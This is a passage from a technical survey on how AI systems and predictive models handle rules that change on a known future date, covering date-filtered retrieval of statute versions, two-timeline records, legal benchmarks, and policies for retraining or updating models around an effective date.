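To find out how the evaluation date affects the answer inside the two large models, Ahmed and colleagues ran a pair of prompts that differed only in that date. They took the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) at that date in the prompt where the document was valid and copied them into the prompt where it had expired. This moved the preference back towards the old answer by 7.82 logits in Llama and 23.08 in Qwen. A logit is a score on a logarithmic scale, so a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of the old answer by about 2,500. Copying the activations at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the preference by at most 0.04 logits.

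Those large shifts come from a swap at the start of the network, where the activations contain little more than the date, so they mainly confirm that the date determines the answer. Tracing the effect through later layers was more informative, because it identified a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, that helped carry the date into the decision. The same heads contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or checked whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models thus seem to judge validity with a general mechanism for comparison, which needs a boundary to compare the date with. The test used at most 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched its answers correctly on them.

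A system can also try to keep expired documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It scores each document as 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency, + 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance. When the documents had correct dates, the re-ranker lowered P by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medicine and law, but P remained between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the gains were small or absent, and with wrong dates the re-ranker never selected the current document.

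Choosing the newest document is also the wrong way to find the current rule when a change has been announced but has not taken effect. In November 2024, the newest document on section 574b was the reform act, but the old rule still applied. Filtering documents by validity interval, which the next section covers, avoids this error.

### Proposed, enacted, postponed and in force

A system has to know how firm an end date is before it can attach that date to the old rule. The European Union's AI Act shows how the status of a change can develop. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, recounts that the European Parliament adopted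 an amendment in June 2026 that gave more time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI kept its date of 2 August 2026.

For the high-risk duties, a system should treat each status differently:

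| Status | Period | What a system can tell a user |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 2021 to 2024 | The duties do not apply, and both content and date may change |
| Enacted | From July 2024 | The duties will apply from 2 August 2026 unless lawmakers amend the Act |
| Postponed | From the 2026 amendment | The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Applicable | From 2 December 2027 | The duties apply |

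A model with a cutoff in early 2026 may have learned that the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply from August 2026. If its prompt correctly gives today's date as December 2026, the model will wrongly infer that those duties already apply. Knowing today's date makes this error more likely, and only checking the Act's current status prevents it.

A rule can also be in force without governing the case at hand. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax law that is in force in October but covers only taxable events from the following January. Conversely, a more lenient criminal law can apply to acts committed before it was enacted. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes a Korean rule that uses the facts of one period to determine a company's status for the next. A program that tracks only the text in force gets such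 cases wrong.

Researchers are only starting to test whether models can determine a rule's status. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether models can give the effective date of a version of a statute, identify the version in force at a given time, and judge whether a given version was in force then. It does not test whether a model can tell a bill from an enacted law.

To interpret an announcement, a model must also distinguish a scheduled event from a completed one, a difference often expressed through grammar. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tested inference in Chinese and Japanese. When the premise was about the future and the conclusion about the present, every model except Claude 3.5 consistently accepted the conclusion, which is like inferring "emails are valid" from "emails will be valid". *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) used English stories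 with sentences such as "Lena was running downstairs", which leaves open whether she arrived. Models were much worse than people at judging the outcome of such unfinished events, though they did well on completed ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models preferred the past tense even for future events, and that this preference was stronger after fine-tuning. None of these studies used announcements of new rules, but they give an operator reason to write explicit dates instead of relying on "will" or "is changing".

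### Rewriting a vague notice

Suppose a landlords' association put this notice into its assistant's system prompt in November 2024:

> Please note that the rules for tenants' objections are changing in the new year. Emails will be accepted.

After New Year, "the new year" could mean 2025 or 2026. The notice does not identify the provision, describe the old rule or say how to treat an email from December. A better version would be:

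> This notice concerns the form of a tenant's objection to the termination of a lease under section 574b of the German Civil Code. Objections made up to and including 31 December 2024 must be in writing, with a handwritten signature. For objections made on or after 1 January 2025, text form is enough, and an email that names the sender meets this requirement. The date of the objection decides which rule applies, even if the question comes later. The change has been enacted and was promulgated on 29 October 2024. This notice does not cover other declarations about a lease.

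The evidence is strongest for the two dates, since stating an end of validity raised Qwen2.5-72B's correct switches from 6 to 50. The dates also let the operator install the notice before the new rule takes effect without making the model apply it early.

The wording of the new rule should come from the Act. Wu and Xiao found that the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on invented documents from 70% to 97%, while an explanation the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. The benefit was smaller on real contracts, where the source's definition corrected about half of the errors.

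Restating the old rule can interfere with a model's recall of the new one. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, earlier information in a prompt interfered with recall of later information more than the reverse. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that wrong answers drift towards older values as updates accumulate. *When Context Changes* (2026) attributes such errors to competition between earlier and updated statements, even though both remain visible to the model. The notice still needs the old rule, because users will keep asking about objections from 2024. One old rule with an end date should cause little interference, but a running log of every past amendment could cause a lot.

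The argument for the scope and status lines relies on examples such as the tax law and the postponed AI Act duties. No experiment cited here measures how much either line improves a model's answers.

The notice should probably come before the user's question. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models to ignore everything after a certain date. The instruction worked better before the question than after it, and "Use only information available before [date]" worked better than "Assume today is [date]." Their task was to suppress later knowledge, so the result is only indirect evidence for a notice that adds a rule. Jeripity Venkata's results also favor putting the notice first, since models resisted a new source more once they had given an answer.

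The association should also avoid adding "always follow this notice", because Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that this instruction would make the model follow the notice even after it had expired.

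## Retrieving the version in force on a given date

An ordinary retrieval system ranks documents by how closely they match the question. It usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. This works badly for versions of the same rule. The old and new texts of section 574b differ by one phrase, so both match a tenant's question about equally well. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) points out that article numbers don't help either. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% for 2018 and at 25% from 2022.

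Some systems avoid choosing between versions by storing only the current text. They then have no source for questions about earlier versions, or about a law that parliament has passed but that is not yet in force.

### Filtering by the as-of date

A system that stores every version can select among them by date:

1. It extracts the as-of date t from the question. For the tenant, this is the date of the objection.
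2. It keeps only the versions whose validity interval contains t, so that start ≤ t < end. The end is the first day on which the version no longer applies, which for the written-form rule is 1 January 2025.
3. It ranks the remaining texts by relevance.
4. It gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer.

Retrieving by date suits foreseeable changes because the operator can load the new text as soon as the official gazette publishes it, and nobody has to switch the system over when the text takes effect. If no version covers the date, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* requires the system to report that instead of using the current text.

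The dates belong in the database because models recall them poorly. *LexKairos* asked models, without giving them any documents, which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and none was right more than 61% of the time. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 67% to 91% when the model only had to judge whether a named version was in force, but made almost no difference when it had to name the version itself (60% without reasoning, 59% with).

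Cymbler and colleagues tested the method with eleven models on 209 questions about 33 articles of the French tax code. When given the current version of the right article, the models gave the correct article and value in 2.7% of cases on average, about the same as from memory (3.0%). They did so in 99.1% of cases when given the version that applied on the date in the question. A complete system that had to find both the article and the version reached 98.3%.

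The low scores largely result from how the researchers selected the questions. They kept only questions that no model had answered from memory and whose answers were almost always missing from the current text. The high scores are more informative because they show that models of very different sizes can find the right value once they have the right version. But finding the article was fairly easy because 84% of the questions contained its number. A tenant who doesn't know about section 574b would give the system less information to search with.

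The French collection also includes versions that parliament has enacted but that have not yet taken effect, with effective dates as late as 2031. Cymbler and colleagues warn that a system may return such a version for a question about the present, an error they call future-law leakage. Their questions do not test for this error, which is the one that matters most before a new version takes effect.

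The same filter can work outside statutes. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system for notices, fee schedules and product terms. The system checks whether a retrieved clause belongs to the version in effect and whether the document covers the jurisdiction, type of applicant and period in the question.

### Records with two time lines

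Database designers distinguish valid time, when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, when the database recorded it. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a medical system that stores both times for each relation it extracts from patients' notes. For a law, valid time is the validity interval, and transaction time begins when the system records the law.

Suppose a system loaded the reform of section 574b on the day of its promulgation. Its records would look like this:

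| Record | Required form | Applies to objections made | Held as correct by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Written form | On any date until further notice | Until 28 October 2024 |
| B | Written form | Up to 31 December 2024 | From 29 October 2024 |
| C | Text form | From 1 January 2025 | From 29 October 2024 |

Without validity intervals, the system would apply the newest text too early. If it stored only validity intervals, it would overwrite record A, and nobody could later tell why it had told a landlord on 1 October that an objection in February would need a signature. That answer was correct given the records the system held at the time. With both time lines, the operator can also find and correct earlier answers that relied on record A for dates after New Year.

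American income tax shows that the second time line can change the answer. The tax authority publishes each year's inflation-adjusted amounts in documents called Revenue Procedures, usually the previous autumn. On 1 February 2018, the 2018 amounts were those in Revenue Procedure 2017-58. Congress had changed the tax law, however, and on 5 March Revenue Procedure 2018-18 replaced those amounts for the same tax year. A system therefore needs to know which year a document covers and which document for that year is the latest. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* tested this rule on the tax years 2013 to 2023, and the rule selected the right document for all eleven. Selecting the latest document issued before the filing date gave the wrong one every time, because that document already covered the following year.

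### The German statute benchmark

Prior and colleagues tested date filtering on 312 questions about six German statutes. A language model drafted 697 questions with answers from the historical texts, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on amendments made after November 2024, 113 need an older version of one provision, and 84 need several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one question, an auditor's negligent report of March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but today's cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

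The models answered in four settings. In the first they had only their memory, and in the second they could search the web. The other two used the date filter, in which a program extracted the date from the question, the model named the statute, and the program discarded every version not in force on that date. One then retrieved sections by comparing embeddings, while the other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose sections.

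Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave separate scores from 0 to 1 for the outcome, the reasoning, the choice of provisions and the choice of version. To check these scores, a legal expert also scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85 and differed by 0.12 on average. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 overall. It was highest for outcomes (0.86) and lowest for the choice of provisions (0.55).

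Cymbler and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may share the bias towards current law that it is supposed to detect. The reference answers reduce this risk, and the judge's agreement with the expert makes a severe bias unlikely. But the two agreed less on answers from memory or web search (kappa 0.59 to 0.64) than on answers with retrieved statutes (0.73 to 0.81), so the scores for the first two settings are less certain.

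The next table shows the share of the 115 post-cutoff answers that received full marks for applying the right version, and the number of refusals:

| Setting | ChatGPT-5.1: right version | Refusals | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 13.9% | 0 | 5.2% | 22 |
| Web search | 16.5% | 0 | 55.7% | 0 |
| Date filter, table of contents | 73.0% | 2 | 71.3% | 2 |
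| Date filter, embeddings | 74.8% | 1 | 70.4% | 0 |

In the memory-only setting, the models received no legal texts, but the prompt still instructed them to rely solely on the texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient. They could therefore have refused every question and still followed the prompt. ChatGPT-5.1 refused none, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused about one in five.

Web search helped Claude a lot and ChatGPT-5.1 hardly at all. Searching was optional for each model, so ChatGPT-5.1 may have searched less often or with worse queries.

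The share of correct outcomes overstates how well the models did. Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of cases, but none of its answers earned full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions ask whether something was lawful or valid, and a guess is right half the time on those. Even with the date filter, both models got the outcome right in 83% to 87% of cases but earned full marks for reasoning in only 46% to 51%.

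When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of the questions, accuracy fell substantially, but they give no figure. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the filter and how much from having the statutes at all. The French experiment is better evidence on this point because the researchers could change only the version of an article.

The post-cutoff test also had to use older models, since newer ones may have learned these amendments in training. The results still indicate what can happen when a law changes after a model's cutoff, but the web search figures may be of little use for judging current models, which may search better.

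For the questions that need an older version, the researchers used the newer ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. On the single-provision questions, the date filter and embeddings raised the share of answers with the right version from 35% to 56% for ChatGPT-5.2, from 15% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 12% to 48% for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with answering from memory. ChatGPT-5.2 refused more often when it had documents. It refused 1 of the 113 single-provision questions from memory but 11 with embeddings, and 20 of the 84 multi-provision questions. Some of these refusals may have been right, if the search had missed a section the model needed.

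Web search worked less well for older law. When the researchers split the historical questions at 30 October 2014, models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on outcomes for the later questions. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues attribute this to search engines favouring recent pages, and they call their evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves mixed. After a reform takes effect, search engines' preference for recent pages helps with new cases but makes it harder to answer a tenant who asks about an objection from the month before the reform.

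### Search agents trained to use dates

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained one for Chinese law, called LegalSearch-R1. It can search the web, open pages and query a local collection of 16 statutes in all their historical versions. In the local collection, a language model first extracts the date and legal terms from the query, and a filter removes versions not in force. Three search methods then rank the remaining provisions, and the system combines their rankings:

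score(d) = 3/(60 + r₁) + 2/(60 + r₂) + 1/(60 + r₃)

In this formula, r₁ is the rank of provision d by exact keywords, r₂ is its rank by embeddings, and r₃ is its rank by BM25, a standard measure of word overlap. A provision ranked first on all three scores 6/61, or about 0.098. The date is not part of the score, so a close match to the question cannot compensate for a text being from the wrong period.

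Fan and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning. It made several attempts at each question, and training reinforced those that scored above their average. The reward depended on the format and the final answer, not on whether a query included a date. Even so, the trained agent wrote 502 queries with dates on one set of test tasks and 537 on another, while comparable agents built on the same base model wrote between 97 and 227.

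The largest gain came on the task of reproducing the exact text of an article as it stood in a given year. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, while the next best system, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.3 from memory. Most of this gap is probably due to the local collection, which contains the texts. On the other six tasks in the main test, the two systems' averages are almost equal (49.1 and 48.4). This is a good result for LegalSearch-R1, which has only 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show that better handling of dates improves legal reasoning in general.

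One of their cases shows how the two kinds of search can work together. In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent learned from the web that the 2021 Civil Code had changed the priority of notarized wills. It then retrieved the older Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarized one. The comparison systems applied the current code and reached the opposite conclusion.

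### Writing the new version from the amending act

A date filter needs the full text of each version, but an amending act usually contains only instructions for changing the old text. Somebody has to apply those instructions, a step lawyers call consolidation. Some amendments are far longer than the one to section 574b, and official consolidated texts can be late. Prior, Hof and colleagues found in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (2025) that the text on the German government's website still did not include the changes from an act of May 2024 at the end of July 2025.

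Later work often cites another finding from their paper, that language models consolidate only 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments exactly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the old text of a provision and the amending instructions, and compared its output with the real new version, ignoring differences in spacing. The two matched in 50.3% of 908 cases, with rates of 76% for the Criminal Code and 30% for the Income Tax Act. The final text matched in 20.5% of 117 chains, which averaged 2.8 successive amendments. If each step succeeded half the time independently, about 14% of chains of that length would match, so errors accumulating from step to step are enough to explain the lower rate for chains.

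These errors are hard to detect from automatic similarity scores, which ranged from 93% to 99%. A legal expert rated 100 of the inexact texts and found that 36 changed the substance of a provision and another 12 made a major change or affected people's rights. Most were easy to fix once noticed.

The figures are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and the researchers attribute the poor results on income tax mainly to errors in extracting text from PDF files. Results also vary widely between systems. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2025) reports a success rate above 63% on a difficult French bill, and Prior, Hof and colleagues cite a rule-based Japanese system from 2008 that reached 99% on well-structured files. When a change is foreseeable, a lawyer normally has time to check the new text before it takes effect.

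### Judges that check whether a document is current

An operator can add a second language model, or judge, to check whether the documents cited in an answer are still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four such judges on internet technical standards, whose publisher records which standard has replaced which. They wrote 48 answers that each cited a replaced standard. Each judge saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, without any sentence saying that one had replaced the other.

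When the judges also had a correct entry from the publisher's record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Record with the gap | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
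|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges caught fewer outdated answers with an incomplete record than with no record. They usually passed these answers without comment, even when the entry contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. With the warning, three judges again caught most of the outdated answers that the incomplete record had led them to miss, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it had the record without the warning.

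Shah and colleagues deleted the entries at random. Real records are more likely to lack recent amendments than older ones, so a gap is most likely just after a new rule takes effect, when many people ask about it. The test also covers only one collection and only changes that replace a whole document. A statute that changes by a phrase would probably be harder to check, since the judge would have to notice which part had changed.

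### Where date filtering fails

The filter needs a date for the question and dates for the documents. Some questions give only a relative date, such as "yesterday", and others contain several dates. If a landlord gives notice on 10 December 2024 and the tenant objects on 20 January 2025, a program that takes the first date will retrieve the wrong rule on the form of the objection.

Documents may lack dates too. *post-graph-rag* (2026) treats a relation without a stated interval as always valid, so an undated guide to the old rule would pass the filter for any date. Excluding undated documents avoids this but loses material that is still correct. Automatic extraction can also produce wrong dates. The prompt that Prior, Hof and colleagues used to read amending acts states that every act has an effective date and forbids leaving it empty, so a model that finds no date cannot report this and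 may invent one.

Searching by the correct date can still return the wrong rule if the law has transitional provisions, which keep an old rule in force for some cases. South Korea introduced new size limits for small and medium-sized companies on 1 January 2015, but companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018. A filter set to 2016 returns the new limits, which are wrong for those companies. Korean amending laws place such exceptions in addenda, separate from the main text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that a fixed list of the main provisions, each in the right version, contained only 48% of what a decision needed. A program that also looked for addenda still in effect found everything needed, but only about a quarter of what it retrieved was necessary.

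A hand-written program for deciding a company's status matched the status that companies reported for 2015 to 2017 in 83% to 86% of cases without the exception, and in 89% to 90% with it. It is less clear that language models benefit from the extra retrieval. When four models wrote such programs themselves, the planned comparison showed no advantage across the four from retrieving more than the fixed list.

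A question can also involve two versions of the rules. A landlord may ask how the rules on objections differ before and after New Year, and a filter with a single date will return only one version. Cymbler and colleagues list this among the errors they did not test. The system has to detect that the question involves two dates, run a search for each, and label the results because the two texts look similar.

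Finally, a change may be public before there is any official text to store. If news reports describe a planned reform, a database of enacted law correctly returns the old rule but does not show that it may soon change. A web search can find those reports, much as LegalSearch-R1 learned from a search that the law on wills had changed. The operator could also enter the plan as a record marked "proposed", without a start date, so that the model can mention it but the filter never selects it as the rule in force. This works only if the database treats a record without a start date as not yet in force, whereas *post-graph-rag* by default would treat it as already in force.

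## Updating the model before and after the effective date

Retrieval gives a model the right text without changing its weights. An operator can also change the weights, so that the model applies the new rule even when the text is not supplied. This is often the main option for a numerical predictor, such as a model that scores loan applications, because such a model cannot take a statute as input.

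A model's weights don't track the current date, so it is hard to choose when to update them. Suppose the operator of a tenants' assistant had fine-tuned it on 1 November 2024 to treat emailed objections without a signature as valid, under a rule that took effect on 1 January 2025. The assistant would have given wrong advice for 61 days, and a tenant who followed it could have lost an objection. Updating on 1 January avoids that error, but if the new rule overwrites the old one, the assistant may give wrong advice about objections from December, which the old rule still governs.

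The operator could keep two copies of the model, one for the old rule and one for the new, and choose between them based on the date each question concerns. This requires the same date extraction as a retrieval system and costs more to host. The operator must also train the second copy before the new rule takes effect. That is possible with a language model, because the text of the rule is available beforehand, but not with a predictor trained on outcomes, because there are no outcomes under the new rule yet.

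If a country raises its sales tax on 1 January, a model that forecasts sales there for each of the next three months will have no sales data at the new rate on 31 December and one month of it at the end of January. The first training example with all three outcomes at the new rate will be complete only at the end of March. A lender must wait longer, because a borrower may default years after taking out a loan.

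### Recalibrating and retraining on a schedule

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares four policies for updating a model that predicts loan default from ten inputs, such as income, loan amount and credit score. The data cover 1,347,681 loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. Rahman and Tabassum trained the model on loans issued before 2010 and tested each policy on each year from 2010 to 2018.

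The first policy never updates the model. The second recalibrates it every year by fitting a curve that converts its scores into the default rates seen in the previous year, without changing how it ranks borrowers. The third, rolling retraining, fits a new model every year on the previous three years of loans. The fourth recalibrates or retrains only when the inputs have shifted past a threshold. Rahman and Tabassum assign a cost of 5 units to retraining and 1 to recalibration.

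| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Year-to-year change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual default rates. The year-to-year column is the sum of the absolute changes in AUC and calibration error, so improvements also count as instability.

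Retrained models ranked borrowers best. Recalibration corrected the probabilities almost as well as retraining for a fifth of the cost, but it made the results less steady. The triggered policy achieved about three fifths of retraining's gain in AUC for roughly a quarter of the cost, with one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years. Those three updates cost 7 units, so the reported total of 12 probably includes the first training, which is not counted for the no-update policy.

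The triggered policy's result is optimistic because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. They also assumed the cost weights, and the confidence intervals for year-to-year change overlap heavily.

None of the policies uses an announcement, and each would handle an abrupt, announced change badly. Recalibration preserves the ranking, so it cannot correct a relation that has reversed. Such a reversal may have occurred at the retailer whose discounted customers went from more to less likely to leave. Retraining on a three-year window would, with steady volumes, still draw two thirds of its data from the old regime a year after the change. The triggered policy acts only when the inputs have shifted, so it would miss a change in P(y|x) alone, as would a drift detector without outcomes.

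An operator who knows the effective date can do better by starting the training window on that date, though there will be little data at first. There may be even less than the study implies, because every policy in the study has the previous year's outcomes in time for the next year, and a real lender often would not.

Updating in small steps helps around the effective date. *How do I update my model?* (Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2021) tested update strategies on models that predict how a business process will end, such as whether a bank will accept a loan application. Full retraining and incremental updating gave the best predictions. Incremental updating adjusts the existing model with each batch of finished cases. It was almost immediate, while full retraining could take hours or days. The paper also points out that after an abrupt change some running cases still follow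 the old process, so the updated model has to handle both old and new processes.

### Methods that adapt ahead of drift

Some methods try to adapt a model to data that have not arrived yet. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, forecast how the data distribution will move and train on a sample that resembles the forecast. In their stock-market example, an operator retrains a model every month on the previous two years of data. The method works as follows:

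1. It treats each past month as an exercise, with the two preceding years as training data and the month itself as the test.
2. A generator takes a summary of how the data have been changing and gives every sample in the two years a weight.
3. A model fitted to the weighted sample predicts the test month. Its squared errors measure how far the weighted sample is from that month's data, and training adjusts the generator to reduce them.
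4. For a new month, the generator weights the latest two years, and the operator trains the actual forecaster on the result.

Li and colleagues trained the generator on the months from 2011 to 2015 and tested the method on 2016 to 2020. They limit the method to drift that follows a pattern, such as a trend or a seasonal cycle.

The method cannot prepare for a new rule because, in its second step, the generator only reweights cases that have already happened. If an unsigned email was invalid in every case from 2023 and 2024, it will also be invalid in every reweighted version of those cases.

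PROCEED, from Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, adjusts the weights of the forecaster instead of the training sample. It starts from the delay in the sales example. With a horizon of H steps, the newest complete training example at time t is the one from t − H. For each forecast, PROCEED takes four steps:

1. It fine-tunes the forecaster on that newest complete example.
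2. It condenses the example and the current input window into two short vectors, c(t−H) and c(t), and takes the difference δ = c(t) − c(t−H) as its estimate of the drift.
3. A second network turns δ into factors that scale the forecaster's weights up or down.
4. The adjusted forecaster makes its prediction, and PROCEED then discards the adjustment.

The method learns which adjustment suits which drift by training on pairs of past samples in shuffled order. On five datasets, covering electricity, weather and traffic, it reduced average error by 21.9% compared with forecasters that were never updated, and by 10.9% compared with other online methods.

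Zhao and Shen also report that the delay roughly doubles the error of ordinary online learning. That figure overstates the drift because their comparison updates the model on the example from one step earlier, which shares all but one of its outcomes with the forecast the model is about to make.

PROCEED uses only past observations. On 31 December these include no sales at the new tax rate, so δ cannot reflect the effect of the rise. If customers bought early to avoid the tax, PROCEED may extrapolate the December peak as a trend and forecast more growth just as sales fall. After the effective date it has an advantage, because it can use January's sales immediately, two months before the first training example with outcomes entirely under the new rate is complete.

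*Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) is a later variation on the same idea. It fine-tunes a model on each past period and combines the resulting models according to where their weights are heading over time. That trend is based only on past periods, so it does not reflect a change announced for a future date, and the announcement has to be supplied separately.

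### Continued pretraining

An operator can train a language model on the announcement itself. The broadest way to do this is continued pretraining, which resumes the first stage of training on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied this method to six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, using educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news before and after the cutoff.

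The average score rose for five of the six models on both sets of questions, and the average over thirteen general tasks stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. These averages hide a good deal of movement on individual questions. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on which each model's answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

| Model | Before cutoff: newly right | Before cutoff: newly wrong | After cutoff: newly right | After cutoff: newly wrong |
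|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 7.8% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| OLMo2-1B | 15.1% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.9% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

On true-or-false questions, up to 17% of answers went from right to wrong. Some of the original right answers were lucky guesses, especially on questions about events after the cutoff, which the original model could not have known about. Still, an operator who needs the model to get one particular rule right cannot rely on good average accuracy.

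Much of the gain may come from something other than learning about new events. Öncel and colleagues also tested the models on news published after the last training page. No training page could have reported those events, yet five of the six models still improved. The average gain across all six was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main set of post-cutoff questions.

*TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark built from successive web crawls, found that models trained only on new data forgot a significant amount about older crawls, and that mixing in older data was essential to prevent this. The old knowledge that did survive was retained partly because the new crawls repeat it. Only 30% to 40% of their pages had addresses that no earlier crawl contained. When a rule has changed, however, mixing in older data also repeats the superseded rule. *LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) describes a case where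 training again on old court judgments risked reinforcing precedents that later ones had replaced.

Tests of two models on Norwegian law suggest that broad training is a poor way to teach a model a particular provision. The National Library of Norway further trained Google's Gemma 4 to make a Norwegian model, Borealis 2. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, asked both models for 503 amounts, limits and other values in Norwegian law as of a given date. Borealis 2 got 14 right and Gemma 4 got 23. They gave outdated values about equally often (25 and 26 times), and most of their other answers matched neither the correct value nor an earlier one.

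Nicolaysen also counted answers that gave a value that took effect only after the date in the question, the error a premature update would cause. Only Gemma 4 made this error on 31 questions, and only Borealis 2 made it on 4 others. The two models differ in several stages of training, so the study cannot show which stage caused the difference.

Waiting until more has been written online about a change may not be enough either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three assistants on Indian contract law. They scored 80% to 100% on two groups of questions about long-settled doctrine. On ten questions about a 2018 amendment and related recent cases, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, although the amendment was about eight years old. Ten questions is a small sample, and the newer law may be harder, but the result is consistent with decades of older writing outweighing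 a recent change.

### Separate adapters for separate periods

An operator can preserve a model's knowledge of the old rule by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing new information in an adapter, a small set of added weights. LexTempus does this while training on court judgments in chronological order. It trains one adapter until new text becomes markedly harder to predict than recent text, then freezes that adapter and starts another. To process a passage, it blends the adapters, giving more influence to those trained on similar text.

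Santosh and Vuong tested LexTempus with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, perplexity was 3.22 with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.53 with a single adapter and 2.46 with LexTempus. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came with the single adapter.

For an announced change, LexTempus would start a new adapter late, or might not start one at all, because a reform that replaces one phrase in section 574b would barely make legal text harder to predict. Its blending would not separate the old and new rules either, since a question about an objection in December 2024 reads almost exactly like one about an objection in January 2025. An operator who knows the effective date could avoid both problems by training the adapter in advance and selecting it by the as-of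 date.

*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) selects models by date. It trains separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024, and for each question it switches off every model whose slice ends after the question's date. This reliably keeps out later knowledge. But the slices group texts by when they were written, and an announcement of a new rule is written while the old one still applies. For a question from February 2025, all the models are available, and the newest has learned mostly from texts that treat the written form as law.

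### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact by finding the weights that most affect the model's answer about a subject and changing them so that the model answers differently. Most methods replace the old answer with the new one, which is wrong when the old rule still governs older cases.

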